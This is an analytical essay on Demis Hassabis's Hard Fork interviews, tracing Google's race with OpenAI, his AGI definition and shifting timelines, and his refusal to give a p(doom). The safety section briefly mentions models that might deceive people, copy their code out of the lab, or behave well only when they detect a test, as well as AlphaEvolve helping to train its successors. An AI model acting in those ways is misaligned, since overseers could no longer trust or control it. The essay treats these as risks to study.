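# Demis Hassabis on the Hard Fork podcast: AGI timelines, the AI race, risk and abundance

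## The two interviews and Google's competition with OpenAI

Demis Hassabis is a British researcher who co-founded the AI lab DeepMind in 2010 and led it, later under the name Google DeepMind, until August 2026. He has appeared twice on Hard Fork, a weekly New York Times technology podcast, in February 2024 and May 2025. Its hosts are Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at the Times, and Casey Newton, who runs the newsletter Platformer. Between the two interviews, Hassabis shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in chemistry for AlphaFold, a DeepMind system that predicts a protein's three-dimensional structure from its amino acid sequence.

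Much of both interviews is about artificial general intelligence, or AGI, by which Hassabis means a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human mind. An AGI timeline is an estimate of when such a system will arrive, given as a date, a range or a probability distribution. In 2024 the hosts also asked for his p(doom), his estimate of the probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe.

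### The recordings

Roose and Newton recorded the first interview on Wednesday 21 February 2024, and the Times published it that Friday. Google had just released Gemini 1.5 Pro, the newest of its large general-purpose models, and Gemma, a much smaller model that developers could run on a laptop. Between recording and publication, Google suspended Gemini's ability to generate images of people. Critics had objected to its pictures of people of colour in Nazi-era uniforms, according to the note accompanying Hard Fork's *Demis Hassabis on Chatbots to AGI* (2024). The published episode includes a segment of about a minute and a half on the controversy. The rest of the hour covered open and closed models, life inside Google, public hostility to AI, medicine, AGI, p(doom) and the concentration of power.

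The second interview came out on 23 May 2025. The hosts had gone to Google's headquarters in Mountain View, California, for I/O, the company's annual developer conference, and spoke to Hassabis the day after the opening keynote. This time they asked about AGI timelines, safety, China, jobs and schooling. They also asked about AlphaEvolve, a system in which Gemini models generate computer programs and an automatic test selects the best for further rounds.

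At the start of that episode, Hard Fork's *Demis Hassabis on Living in an A.I. Future* (2025), the hosts disclosed two interests relevant to an interview about Google's rivalry with OpenAI. The Times, Roose's employer, is suing OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright violations in the training of AI systems. Newton's boyfriend works at Anthropic, the company behind the chatbot Claude, which Google both invests in and competes with.

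The written record of the 2024 interview consists of show notes, chapter marks and a Shortform summary, *Demis Hassabis on the Path From Chatbots to A.G.I.* The summary paraphrases Hassabis, so the account of that interview here is also a paraphrase. The 2025 interview has a full, software-generated transcript, but it garbles names (Hassabis becomes "Asabas") and doesn't label speakers. A host's remark can therefore be attributed to Roose or Newton only where the context shows which of them spoke.

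### Google's position in 2024

DeepMind's founders set out to solve intelligence and then use it, in Hassabis's phrase, "to solve everything else". Fortune's *How Demis Hassabis is leading Google through an innovator's dilemma* (2026) reports that they sold the company to Google in January 2014 for about $500 million, turning down a higher offer from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta. It also says the sale helped create Google's chief rival, because Elon Musk and Sam Altman started OpenAI out of fear that Google would monopolize AI.

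Eight years later OpenAI released ChatGPT, which alarmed Google's management. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other AI research group, and put Hassabis in charge of both. In *Google DeepMind*, Hassabis and Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and its parent, Alphabet, told employees that the changes would accelerate the company's progress in AI. The first Hard Fork interview came at an awkward time for Hassabis, because his organisation was new, its chatbot was in second place and its image generator had been discredited. His strongest advantage was technical. According to Shortform, Gemini 1.5 Pro could take in up to a million tokens (words or pieces of words) at once, and Google had tested it with ten million, enough for very large books or whole films.

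The hosts spent four and a half minutes of that interview on the benefits of being inside Google. Hassabis's fullest account of them in print comes from a January 2026 conversation with Fortune's editor-in-chief at Davos. He said he knew in 2014 that he was selling DeepMind for less than it was worth, but he wanted Google's computing power, which he expected to bring AGI and its scientific uses closer. Google also gave his researchers the years they needed for a problem like protein structure. And a laboratory inside Google can release a new model to billions of people and learn from their reactions immediately.

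Hassabis told Fortune that even Google did not have enough computing power for two separate projects to build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. This was his main reason for merging DeepMind with Google Brain. OpenAI never had to combine two laboratories with separate histories. Hassabis estimates that Google needed another year to eighteen months to rebuild its internal systems so that it could quickly add each new model to Search, YouTube and Chrome.

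The 2024 interview also covered open and closed models. Anyone may download an open model's weights, the numbers it has learned in training, and adapt them. A closed model stays on its maker's computers, and customers use it through an app or a paid connection. Google offers both kinds, including the open Gemma and the closed Gemini. Hassabis explained his reasoning that August on Google DeepMind's own podcast, according to notes published in *Demis Hassabis — Google DeepMind* (Stein-Perlman, 2024). He said openness is almost always good, except for technology with dangerous as well as useful applications. He thought open release was fine for the time being but would become dangerous in two to four years, or once systems acted more on their own. One answer was for laboratories to open only models about a year behind the frontier.

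Gemma fits that rule, but the rule also suits Google's commercial interest, since it lets a company charge for its best model and give away a lesser one to attract developers. That does not make the safety argument wrong, but it makes Google's conduct in 2024 poor evidence of how much the argument influenced the company. On the race itself, Hassabis said in the same conversation that Gemini was only a year old, and he hoped it would be "right at the forefront" by the next one.

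### The "engine room" in May 2025

The hosts found Google more confident by the following spring. Newton recalled that two years earlier it was "still trying to make BARD a thing", referring to Bard, its poorly received first answer to ChatGPT. Gemini now ranked first on LM Arena, a public leaderboard where users vote between rival models' answers, and Google's executives announced that the Gemini app had 400 million monthly users. One of the hosts took that number seriously because people have to seek out the app. He gave less credit to Google's figure of 1.5 billion monthly users for AI Overviews, since Google puts those summaries at the top of its search results. ChatGPT still had more users than Gemini.

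More broadly, Roose claimed that Google had become "AGI-pilled", slang for being convinced that AGI is real and near. He remembered Google researchers treating the subject as an eccentricity of the DeepMind people in London, but now he heard senior executives discuss it openly. Newton partly agreed. He said people at Google might be talking about AGI more, but what they were building looked to him like AI fitted into "Google shape holes", and he saw little sign that anyone had scrapped the old products and started over.

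Hassabis accepted the phrase when the hosts put it to him. He said AI was becoming more central to the company, called Google DeepMind "the engine room of Google", and said that perhaps some of DeepMind's ethos was spreading to the rest of the firm. He also gave a technical reason for running products and science from the same place. He estimated that about 90 percent of the work in either goes into the underlying general model, and the rest is special data or expertise for the field. What researchers learn in one field then goes back into the general model. The cheap, fast Flash models depend on the same work, because Google trains them by distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a large one.

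This is a good argument for a central laboratory, but it does not settle the hosts' disagreement, because a laboratory that supplies Search, Gmail and YouTube also fits Newton's picture of a company that adds AI to what it already sells. The hosts had doubts about the business as well. AI Mode, Google's new conversational search, carried no advertising yet and cost much more to run than an ordinary search, and one host thought it was an open question whether Google could replace the income if people searched less. Hassabis also described a digital assistant that would shield its owner's attention from other companies' algorithms, and one of the hosts wondered what Google's advertising team would think of that.

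The hosts then asked whether it leads to difficult conversations when an engineer joins DeepMind to build AGI and Google wants their help with a shopping feature that lets people try on clothes. Hassabis said this rarely comes up because people choose the work that suits them. He said Google is large enough to have engineers on its product teams, and researchers who prefer core research can stick to it. Many like to do both because the prospect of billions of users motivates them. He saw no need to "pivot people to certain things".

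His answer covers staff but not computing power, which is the scarcer resource by his own account of the 2023 merger. A long-range research project and the next Gemini can have separate staffs and still need the same processors. He was franker about the difficulty of developing products. He said the underlying technology changes so fast that a team has to design for what models will be able to do in a year, which takes product managers with an unusually deep technical understanding.

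### The contest since then

Google's best moment came at the end of 2025. It released Gemini 3 in November, and on 1 December Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, sent his staff a memo declaring a "code red". AP's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman declares ‘code red’ to improve ChatGPT*, which relies on the Wall Street Journal, describes an order to make ChatGPT faster, more reliable and more personal, and to delay other products. Goldman (2025) pointed out that Google had declared its own code red over ChatGPT three years earlier. The alert may be less serious than it sounds, though, since Fortune's interviewer remarked to Hassabis that OpenAI says it declares them all the time.

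Google had lost its advantage by the summer. Gemini 3.5 Pro missed its June launch date by months while OpenAI and Anthropic released stronger models. Nolan (2026) reported in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* that Noam Shazeer, one of the leaders of Gemini, had left for OpenAI and that John Jumper, who shared the Nobel Prize with Hassabis, had gone to Anthropic.

On 5 August 2026 Hassabis stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind. He is now its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist, and he still leads Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug discovery company. In *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, Pichai and Hassabis presented the change as a way to free Hassabis for the larger questions about AGI. Koray Kavukcuoglu, previously Google DeepMind's chief technology officer, took over Gemini and the rest of the daily work as a senior vice president reporting to Pichai.

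Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) quotes Dan Shipper, head of the AI subscription service Every, who thought that Google had to catch up in coding while Hassabis cared more about other research, such as world models (systems that learn to simulate an environment). Google did not attribute the leadership change to late models, and a person familiar with the matter told Axios that Kavukcuoglu had already been more formally involved than Hassabis in recent releases. Some DeepMind employees saw their new head's lack of the chief executive title as a further loss of independence. None of this proves that Hassabis was wrong in 2025 about researchers and products. People leave for many reasons, and several Google employees said publicly that they left over the company's April agreement with the Pentagon. But if Shipper is right, the laboratory's leaders did face a choice between long-range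 research and the next product, whether or not the staff below them did.

In the August notes, Pichai admitted that Google needed to improve in some areas, and Hassabis named Gemini 4 among the models on the way. By late November, Google had released four Gemini models in two months and was back among the top three in AI, according to a headline linked from Taiwanese journalist 林's *Gemini破10億 流量仍不及對手一半* (2026).

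In users Google has gained a great deal of ground since the second interview and is still behind. The Gemini app passed a billion monthly users in August 2026, as SiliconANGLE's *Google's Gemini AI app passes 1 billion monthly active users* (2026) reported, against the 400 million of May 2025. ChatGPT had reached the same mark about ten weeks before. 林 collected two measures of market share from the research firms Sensor Tower and Similarweb:

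| Assistant | Share of AI assistant apps, end of May 2026 (Sensor Tower) | Share of web traffic to generative AI sites, October 2026 (Similarweb) |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 46.4% | 55.7% |
| Gemini | 27.7% | 24.2% |
| Claude | 10.3% | 11.5% |

The columns measure different things, so they do not show a trend from May to October. Similarweb's own series does show one. Gemini's share of web traffic rose from 13.6 percent in October 2025 to about 27.8 percent around May 2026 and then slipped back, while Claude's rose from 2.3 to 11.5 percent over the year. Claude is now a third serious competitor in what the hosts and Hassabis mostly discussed as a race between Google and OpenAI. The web figures understate Google's position because they leave out mobile apps, and therefore much of the use of Gemini on Android phones. The billion figure for the Gemini app also does not include AI Mode, the search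 feature the hosts tried in 2025, which has passed a billion monthly users of its own.

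## What Hassabis means by AGI and when he expects it

DeepMind's founders were working toward AGI long before the company had a chatbot, and how close they are depends on how AGI is defined. In May 2025, Hassabis told Hard Fork that an AGI must be capable of "all of the things that the human brain can do", and added "even theoretically". He said this was a higher bar than what a typical individual can do. A system that matched a typical individual would be a big milestone and very important economically, he said, but he wouldn't call it AGI.

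He had explained the difference more fully the day before, on stage at Google I/O. *Demis Hassabis and Sergey Brin on AI Scaling, AGI Timeline, Robotics*, the host's transcript (Kantrowitz, 2025), includes his description of AGI as a "theoretical construct". He used the human brain as the reference point because, he said, it is the only evidence that general intelligence is possible. An AGI would have to match everything people have ever done with that brain, so it would need the combined range of Einstein, Mozart and Marie Curie. It would also have to understand emotion, though he thought imitating emotion would be a design choice. A year later he told the news site Semafor that an AGI must also understand the physical world.

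No single person meets this definition. A machine could do most office work, and completely change the labour market, years before Hassabis would say that AGI had arrived. Two people can therefore agree about what AI can do and still disagree by years about when AGI will arrive. Hassabis has kept the same definition. In an April 2026 interview on the investment podcast 20VC, he again took the whole human mind as the standard, according to Versolexis's transcript.

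### The invention gap

Hassabis said the AI systems of 2025 lacked two things, one of which was invention. He told the Hard Fork hosts that solving a mathematical conjecture was "pretty good", but that coming up with "the Riemann hypothesis or something as significant as that" was much harder. The Riemann hypothesis is a statement about the distribution of prime numbers that Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859.

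Eighteen months later, AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) reports that Levent Alpöge found the proof with Anthropic's model Claude and released it on 20 November 2026. The proof is written in 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Alpöge guided the approach until, in his words, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

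The proof is a very strong example of solving a problem, but it leaves open whether AI can invent one, because Riemann supplied the conjecture and Alpöge supplied some of the direction. The proof is probably still some evidence of invention, since mathematicians who prove a famous conjecture usually have to guess at many smaller statements along the way. But nobody has seen an AI choose a problem that turns out to deserve a century of work. Recognizing such a problem would take years, because Hassabis wants mathematicians to agree that the conjecture is really important.

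Hassabis does credit AI with a lesser kind of originality. In 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, and its 37th move in the second game was a strategy no one had seen in centuries of play. He told Hard Fork that he had been waiting for such a spark of originality, "at least within the domain", before he started the AlphaFold project.

Getting beyond it may depend on better models of the world. In February 2024 Hassabis told Patel, in *Demis Hassabis*, that a player with a better model of a game has to search less. A brute-force chess program may examine millions of positions before each move, AlphaZero (AlphaGo's more general successor) tens of thousands, and a human grandmaster only a few hundred. Patel later asked how Einstein had arrived at relativity when so many other equations were possible. Hassabis credited intuition and an extremely accurate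 model of physics, which Einstein could run as a mental simulation. He said that with a model that good, a little search from the right starting point can produce something original.

The test Hassabis now proposes for AGI also involves Einstein. In the version that 程 (2026) dates to February 2026 in *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了*, an AI receives only scientific knowledge from before 1901. Without hints, it must derive what Einstein published in 1905: special relativity, the equation E = mc², and his explanations of the photoelectric effect and Brownian motion (the jittering of small particles in a fluid). In the version Kanchwala describes in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, the system has everything up to 1911 and must arrive at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915.

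These versions differ in difficulty. Einstein had the central idea of general relativity, the equivalence of gravity and acceleration, in 1907, so a system with a 1911 cut-off would start with his first step. The 1901 version is in one respect harder than Einstein's task, because his paper on the photoelectric effect drew on measurements that Philipp Lenard published in 1902.

Either version has an advantage over waiting for a great new conjecture because the examiners already know the answer. But people who know the answer can steer a system towards it without meaning to, and a single later textbook in the training data would invalidate the result. A failure would also be hard to interpret. Everything written before 1901 is a tiny fraction of what current models are trained on, and Hassabis told Patel that by far the quickest way to AGI is to use all the knowledge on the web. A system might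 fail because it had too little training data rather than because it could not invent.

The "no hints" condition matters most, because an examiner who asks for a theory in which the speed of light is the same for every observer has already done much of Einstein's work. Hassabis has made this point repeatedly. 图灵人工智能's *让AI像爱因斯坦？* (2026) reports his view that the next hurdle for AI is posing questions rather than answering harder ones. According to Stellar Moments' *The Cautious Optimist* (2026), he argued at Davos that the path to AGI depends on when AI can form hypotheses and theories, not only on how fast it automates coding.

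### The consistency gap

The other gap was consistency, which Hassabis treats as part of the meaning of "general". He told Hard Fork that even top experts should find it very difficult to discover flaws in an AGI, especially trivial ones, whereas the average person could easily find them in the systems of 2025. On stage, he had said that a team of experts should need a couple of months to find an obvious hole in an AGI, while one person needed only a few minutes with the systems of the time.

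His usual example is mathematics. In another interview transcribed by Versolexis, he and Hannah Fry discussed models that win gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad but still make basic mistakes in school maths. On 20VC he called such systems "jagged intelligences" because they can be brilliant when a question is posed one way and fail at something elementary when the wording changes slightly.

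By late 2026 the models were far stronger but still uneven. For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its staff's work and graded the results by hand. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task, although two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

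Epoch's study measured the quality of whole pieces of work, so it does not directly test how long an expert needs to find a trivial flaw. It still counts against any claim that AGI has arrived, because matching skilled employees is a much lower bar than matching Einstein and Curie. The study also bears directly on jaggedness, because it shows that two systems can look equally general on standard tests and still differ a good deal on unfamiliar work. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmarks, but Astra scored 17 points lower on the office tasks.

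### Scaling and new research

One of the Hard Fork hosts asked whether the gaps would close through improvements of two to five percent in each new model, or through a breakthrough that set off an intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in capability as AI systems improve their successors. Hassabis said it could be both, and that Google was working on both.

He uses "scaling" to mean larger models, more computing power during training, and more computing power while a model is answering, which gives it time to "think". He told the I/O audience that AlphaGo and AlphaZero were at about master level when they played their first idea, but far beyond the world champion when they were allowed to think. The difference between the two modes was more than 600 points on the Elo rating scale, and a player with that advantage can expect to take about 97 percent of the points in a match. He warned that the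 real world is harder than board games because a model's errors about it add up over a long plan.

Hassabis argues for new research because he is unsure how far scaling can go. According to Shortform's summary of the 2024 Hard Fork interview, he said current techniques might hit a wall without innovation worthy of a Nobel Prize. Around the same time, he told Patel that nobody knew whether there was a wall, so Google should test it by scaling as hard as possible while putting about half its effort into new architectures and algorithms. He thought large models would be part of the final system but probably wouldn't be enough without a way to search and plan on top of them.

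The two efforts also help each other. A better base model gives researchers more to build on, and he cited AlphaEvolve as an example. He said on 20VC that a new idea may not hold up in the main system unless it is tested at a reasonable scale, so even inventing takes a lot of computing power.

The hosts raised the journalist Karen Hao's argument that companies don't need huge general models that consume so much energy and money, when a narrow one like AlphaFold can do valuable work. Hassabis agreed that narrow models are valuable and wanted more of them. But he said that building them involves general techniques, and that anyone who wants AGI has to pursue both. This is a fair reply if AGI is the goal, but Hao's argument is partly about whether it should be, and he did not address that.

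Over time he has come to think that AGI depends less on undiscovered ideas. In May 2025 he thought it might need one or two more breakthroughs. By April 2026 he put the chance that any were still missing at about 50/50, and said that returns from scaling were smaller than at the start but still substantial. In the same interview he listed several abilities that models lacked, including long-term planning, better memory and continual learning (learning new things after training has ended). He had told Kantrowitz, in *Inside Google DeepMind's AI Strategy*, that continual learning "has not been cracked yet". His list of missing abilities is consistent with the 50/50 estimate if known methods might supply some of them.

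His view of research also reflects well on his employer. Hassabis estimates that Google and DeepMind produced about 90 percent of the breakthroughs behind modern AI, and he expects laboratories that can invent new algorithms to pull ahead. He could still be right, and Google co-founder Sergey Brin, who has the same interest, offered some independent evidence at I/O. Brin said that in simulations of many bodies moving under each other's gravity, better algorithms have historically contributed more than faster computers.

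### Before or after 2030

Brin had joined that conversation unannounced. Near the end, Kantrowitz asked both men whether AGI would come before or after 2030. Brin said before, and Hassabis said "just after". The Singju Post's transcript then attributes the words "Stop sandbagging" to Hassabis, but they make sense only if said to him, and the Hard Fork hosts attributed the accusation to Brin. Sandbagging here means deliberately giving a late estimate in order to beat it.

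The next day, the hosts asked Hassabis what Brin could see that he couldn't, when both had access to the same information. He replied that there was little difference between just before 2030 and just after. He said his own timeline had been "pretty consistent" since 2010, when DeepMind's founders thought of AGI as roughly a 20-year mission, and "amazingly, we're on track". He then put most of the probability on AGI arriving in five to ten years. He gave three reasons for the wide range: anything that far ahead is hard to predict, nobody knows how many breakthroughs are still needed, and people disagree about the definition.

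Hassabis never quite answered the charge of sandbagging, and an outsider cannot check it. His two answers are slightly in tension, because "just after 2030" is at the very start of a range that runs to 2035. They are compatible if he thought AGI was most likely to arrive in the early 2030s but could take much longer.

The claim that he has been consistent is easier to test because he has given many forecasts. Fortune (2023) reported that in May 2023 he thought AGI might be a few years away, maybe within a decade. In June 2025, shortly after the second Hard Fork interview, he told WIRED that AGI had about a 50 percent chance of arriving in the next five to ten years. The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says AGI will hit like ten industrial revolutions* covers the forecast he gave on 20VC in April 2026.

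The next forecast comes from a conversation at Stanford during the week of Google I/O in May 2026, which the university published in June. In the machine-made transcript in McDowell (2026), he expects AGI in "20, 30 plus or minus a year", which must mean 2030, give or take a year. 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026) instead reports the Stanford forecast as three to five years, which the transcript doesn't support. The AI Corner, a newsletter, covers a mid-2026 interview with the computer scientist Wendy Hall. The latest forecast is from an October 2026 Wall Street Journal profile, which Kanchwala summarises.

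| When | What Hassabis said | Dates implied | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | A few years, maybe within a decade | By 2033 | Fortune |
| February 2024 | Would not be surprised by AGI within a decade, or sooner | By 2034 | Shortform |
| May 2025 | Most of the probability is five to ten years out | 2030 to 2035 | Hard Fork |
| June 2025 | About 50 percent in five to ten years | 2030 to 2035 | WIRED |
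| April 2026 | "Very good chance" within five years | By 2031 | The Decoder |
| May 2026 | 2030, give or take a year | 2029 to 2031 | McDowell |
| Mid-2026 | About 50 percent by 2030 | Even odds by 2030 | The AI Corner |
| October 2026 | Two to three years | Late 2028 to late 2029 | Kanchwala |

Between May 2025 and October 2026, the early end of his range became about a year and a half earlier, moving from 2030 to late 2028, and the late end became more than five and a half years earlier, moving from 2035 to late 2029. Most of the change came from his no longer mentioning the slow outcomes.

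The centre of his forecasts has indeed been steady. Twenty years from 2010 is 2030, and even the October range misses that by only months. But the late end moved back a year each year, from 2033 in 2023 to 2034 in 2024 and 2035 in 2025. A forecaster who was firmly on track for 2030 would have gone from seven years to six to five. "Within a decade" is a loose phrase, and he may never have meant the far end seriously, but in that case "on track" didn't rule out much either. When 20VC asked in April 2026 whether his timeline had changed, he said "not really". By October he was telling the Journal, "I'm updating nearer and nearer."

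The ranges also express different kinds of claim, so the table can't be read as a single curve. Saying he wouldn't be surprised by AGI within a decade is a weak commitment. "Most of the probability" means more than half, while the forecast he gave WIRED puts only about half in the same window. The April statement gives no earliest date, and the October one gives no probability. If he still thought in October that the odds of AGI by 2030 were about even, as he had told Hall, he could not also have put most of his probability on the October range of late 2028 to late 2029. Either he changed his mind within months or the October figure is a best guess with considerable unstated doubt.

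His reasons for changing his estimate are clearer. In May he told Axios (*DeepMind CEO*, 2026) that he was more confident the industry had found the right technical path, now that agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little human direction, were starting to work. He also saw "soft self-improvement", meaning that coding agents were making engineers much more productive, though systems were not yet improving on their own. At Stanford he added that several things he had expected later were arriving together.

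This is good evidence that economically useful AI is coming sooner. It is less direct evidence about AGI as he defines it, because an agent can be very useful even if it never poses an important conjecture and experts don't need months to find a flaw in it. Faster engineering should help close both gaps, but how much it will help is a guess. His motives for choosing a date may also have changed since Brin teased him about sandbagging. In the Axios interview, he said he chose his "provocative" language at I/O, where he placed humanity in the "foothills of the singularity", partly to make governments and economists prepare more urgently.

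## Why he gives no p(doom), and how he would reduce the risk

Hassabis gives dates for AGI but declines to give the odds that it ends in catastrophe. The hosts asked for his p(doom) in February 2024 and spent about four and a half minutes on the subject, going by Hard Fork's chapter marks. Most of the published wording of his reply is a paraphrase from notes by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz.

### An answer without a number

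Hassabis began with the disagreement between Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for their work on neural networks. Hinton fears that AI could wipe out humanity, while LeCun dismisses the idea. Hassabis took this as a sign that nobody knows. He added that the technology is too transformative for anyone to foresee its effects, so it is "nonsense" to put a probability on catastrophe. But he was sure the risk is "non-zero". He said even a relatively small risk justifies careful research and debate well before the eve of AGI, though he didn't say what he would count as small. He hoped to have a better answer in five years.

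Five years from that interview is February 2029, which falls within his latest forecast for AGI, so the better answer may come too late to help anyone prepare.

He has not changed his position since. In a December 2025 interview, summarized in TeamDay's *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis with Axios' Mike Allen*, he again called percentages nonsense and said a non-zero risk demands "significant resources and attention". Lila Ibrahim, Google DeepMind's chief AI readiness officer, gave much the same answer in August 2026, telling Royle (2026), in *Google DeepMind chief AI officer warns the odds of AI wiping out*, "It's not zero," and that anything beyond that would be guessing. Others in the field do give estimates. Royle cites Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 percent chance of human extinction within three decades. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, puts the chance of things going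 "really, really badly" at 25 percent.

Mowshowitz objected that people can weigh experts' arguments even when the experts disagree. He was disappointed that Hassabis, after so many years in AI, would not say whether Hinton or LeCun had the better case. He accepted that refusing to give a number may be good public relations, given how people react to one, but thought it a poor way to think about probabilities privately. He also suspected Hassabis was not being entirely candid.

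Other interviews support that suspicion. Hassabis spoke at length to his biographer, Sebastian Mallaby, whose book *The Infinity Machine* launched in London in April 2026 (Fortune, 2026). He told Mallaby that LeCun's lack of concern was "pretty crazy given the uncertainties". He agreed with LeCun that there may be a safe way to build AI, but said nobody yet knows what it is. He added that even if LeCun found it, half the world could still build AI the wrong way.

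He also answered an argument for doom in January 2026, on stage with Amodei in Davos. According to the World Economic Forum's transcript, an audience member suggested that the galaxy may look empty because civilisations destroy themselves with their own technology. Hassabis replied that we should then be able to see the machines that outlived them. He guessed that the really improbable step was the evolution of multicellular life, which is behind us. His reply weighs the argument on its merits, but it doesn't cover a technology that destroys its makers and then dies out itself.

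His refusal is harder to defend next to his AGI forecasts. He told Hard Fork in 2025 that he "obviously" had a probability distribution for when AGI would arrive. AGI has never happened either, experts disagree about it too, and he said that nobody knows how many breakthroughs it still needs. The best reply is that forecasters can extrapolate from years of measured progress in AI, whereas AI catastrophes have no track record. The outcome also depends on what governments and companies do, which is harder to predict than model performance. But poor evidence is a reason to give a wide range, such as 1 to 30 percent, and he could still say whether he thinks Hinton's figure is too high.

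Whether he needs a number depends on which precaution he wants to justify. Suppose a precaution means giving up something worth *C* and removes a fraction *r* of the risk, and a catastrophe with probability *p* would cause a loss *L*. The precaution is worthwhile if *r* × *p* × *L* is greater than *C*. When the possible loss is human extinction, safety research passes this test whether *p* is 0.1 percent or 20 percent. But a long halt to AI development would delay the medicines and energy sources that Hassabis expects from AGI, so *C* is very large, and the decision could depend on which estimate is right.

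Hassabis told Mallaby that he suspects the risk is "significant" but expects things to go well if there is time to do the work properly. In Davos he called technical safety "a very tractable problem if we have the time and space", and said it would be much harder if separate projects were racing each other. He seems to think the danger depends largely on the pace of development, which explains why much of what he proposes is meant to gain time.

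### Testing by the public

In early 2024 his technical ideas were mainly about finding out what a system is doing. He told Patel that the field needed better tests of whether a model can deceive people or copy its own code out of the laboratory. He also wanted narrow AI tools to help scientists analyse more general systems, and sandboxes secure enough to contain an AI and keep hackers out. If a model lied about defying its instructions, he would ideally pause training until researchers understood why. Mowshowitz thought these ideas were useful but did not amount to a plan.

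In May 2025, one of the Hard Fork hosts said he had noticed people in the industry talking less about safety as the models improved, including at the I/O keynote the day before. He asked whether Hassabis was as committed to safety as he had been three or four years earlier. "We're just as committed as we've ever been," Hassabis replied. He said DeepMind's founders had planned for success from the start, and that managing the risks was part of the plan.

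Outsiders can check whether promises were kept, even though they can't measure commitment. TIME's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military* had noted a month earlier that a ten-year-old pledge to keep DeepMind's technology away from military use was "no more", and that Google was selling it to militaries, including those of the United States and Israel. This doesn't refute Hassabis, because military sales are separate from research on controlling AI, but it shows that a safeguard can lapse while the people who asked for it are still in charge.

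Hassabis said he had changed his mind about releasing advanced AI to the public. Five or ten years earlier he might have preferred to keep it in the laboratory and work on it with academics, but he now thought that releasing it had been useful overall. A company may have a hundred or a thousand testers, but tens of millions of users will find failures that the testers miss.

This way of learning works when failures are visible and people can repair the damage. It would be a terrible way to discover that a model can help make a biological weapon, and developers might never catch a model that behaves well whenever it detects signs of a test. Hassabis accepts at least part of this. He said it was great that the industry had been learning while its systems were not yet "that powerful or risky", and that developers also need to know as much as possible before releasing a system.

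Hassabis said things would get "very serious" in two to three years (between mid-2027 and mid-2028), once agents became really capable. He said researchers would then need a "step change" in their ability to understand and control these agents.

Trouble came sooner. In Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), published fourteen months after the podcast, he described the cyber risks from AI as "warning shots". A month earlier, the Trump administration, alarmed by the hacking abilities of Anthropic's models, had frozen the most powerful of them, Mythos and Fable, with an overnight export-control order. Anthropic had to negotiate for two and a half weeks before it could release them. The alarm was largely about what people might do with the models, so it supports the timing of his forecast more than his concern about control. But Amodei had said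 in Davos that Anthropic was also documenting more and more bad behaviour by the models themselves.

### AlphaEvolve and secrecy

The hosts raised AlphaEvolve as a specific case when discussing the period before a release. AlphaEvolve improves programs, and it needs a problem whose solutions a computer can score. A fast Gemini model proposes many changes to a program, much as mutation produces variants of an organism. An evaluation function scores the results, and Hassabis said that a stronger Gemini model also criticises the proposals and helps choose among them. The best programs become the starting point for the next round.

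The scoring lets the system discard bad ideas. One host was struck that the developers made AlphaEvolve more creative by encouraging the model to hallucinate. Hassabis said that most of the resulting ideas make no sense, but one or two may lead somewhere valuable, and scoring can identify those. Because the method depends on scoring, it was still limited to fields such as mathematics and coding, where a computer can check the answer.

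Google had used its AI system AlphaEvolve for chip design, scheduling work in its data centres and matrix multiplication, a basic operation in training AI. One of the hosts said it had also sped up some of the low-level code used to train Google's models. AlphaEvolve was therefore helping, in a small way, to develop its successors. Google had used it for months before announcing it, and the host said someone who works on AI safety worried that Google might do the same with AGI when it ought to be informing the public.

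Hassabis answered that AlphaEvolve was a "very nascent" form of self-improvement. People were still involved, and the gains were a few percentage points on existing tasks. He described a trade-off between careful private testing and getting outside criticism, and said that Google gives early access to trusted testers, sometimes including government safety institutes. The host pointed out that Google had been using the system as well as testing it, and that the concern was about forming good habits before AGI. Hassabis said he didn't know the details of the process, but thought the matter would become more serious once AlphaEvolve, which was then separate from the main work on Gemini, became part of it.

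Hassabis was probably right that AlphaEvolve itself was not dangerous, but the question was about precedent, and he never said at what point Google would tell outsiders about a system it was using only internally. AlphaEvolve was also not completely separate from Gemini if it was already speeding up the code that trains Google's models.

### Racing, pauses and China

Competition gives a lab reasons to keep such a system private and to rush. At the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, Hassabis told Axios that the more AI development becomes a race, the harder it is to keep the technology safe. He said rules work only if most countries accept them. The United States and Britain had just refused to sign the summit's communiqué. He compared the problem to climate change, on which he also saw countries cooperating less than before.

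He has nevertheless opposed a simple pause. In 2023 he refused to sign an open letter calling for a six-month moratorium on training the most powerful models. He told Mallaby that only the signatories would have stopped, that nobody would have monitored them, and that a pause that excluded China would have been useless. He also argued that a long moratorium could make things worse, because chips would keep improving. After ten years, a talented programmer in a garage might have the computing power of a data centre, whereas at present there are only a few leading developers, who all know each other.

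His objections about enforcement are strong. His point about chips is weaker, because it assumes that governments would restrict model training but not hardware. It also concerns a ten-year halt, while the letter asked for six months. If safety depends on a small group of developers who know each other, that is a reason for them to make an agreement while the group is still small.

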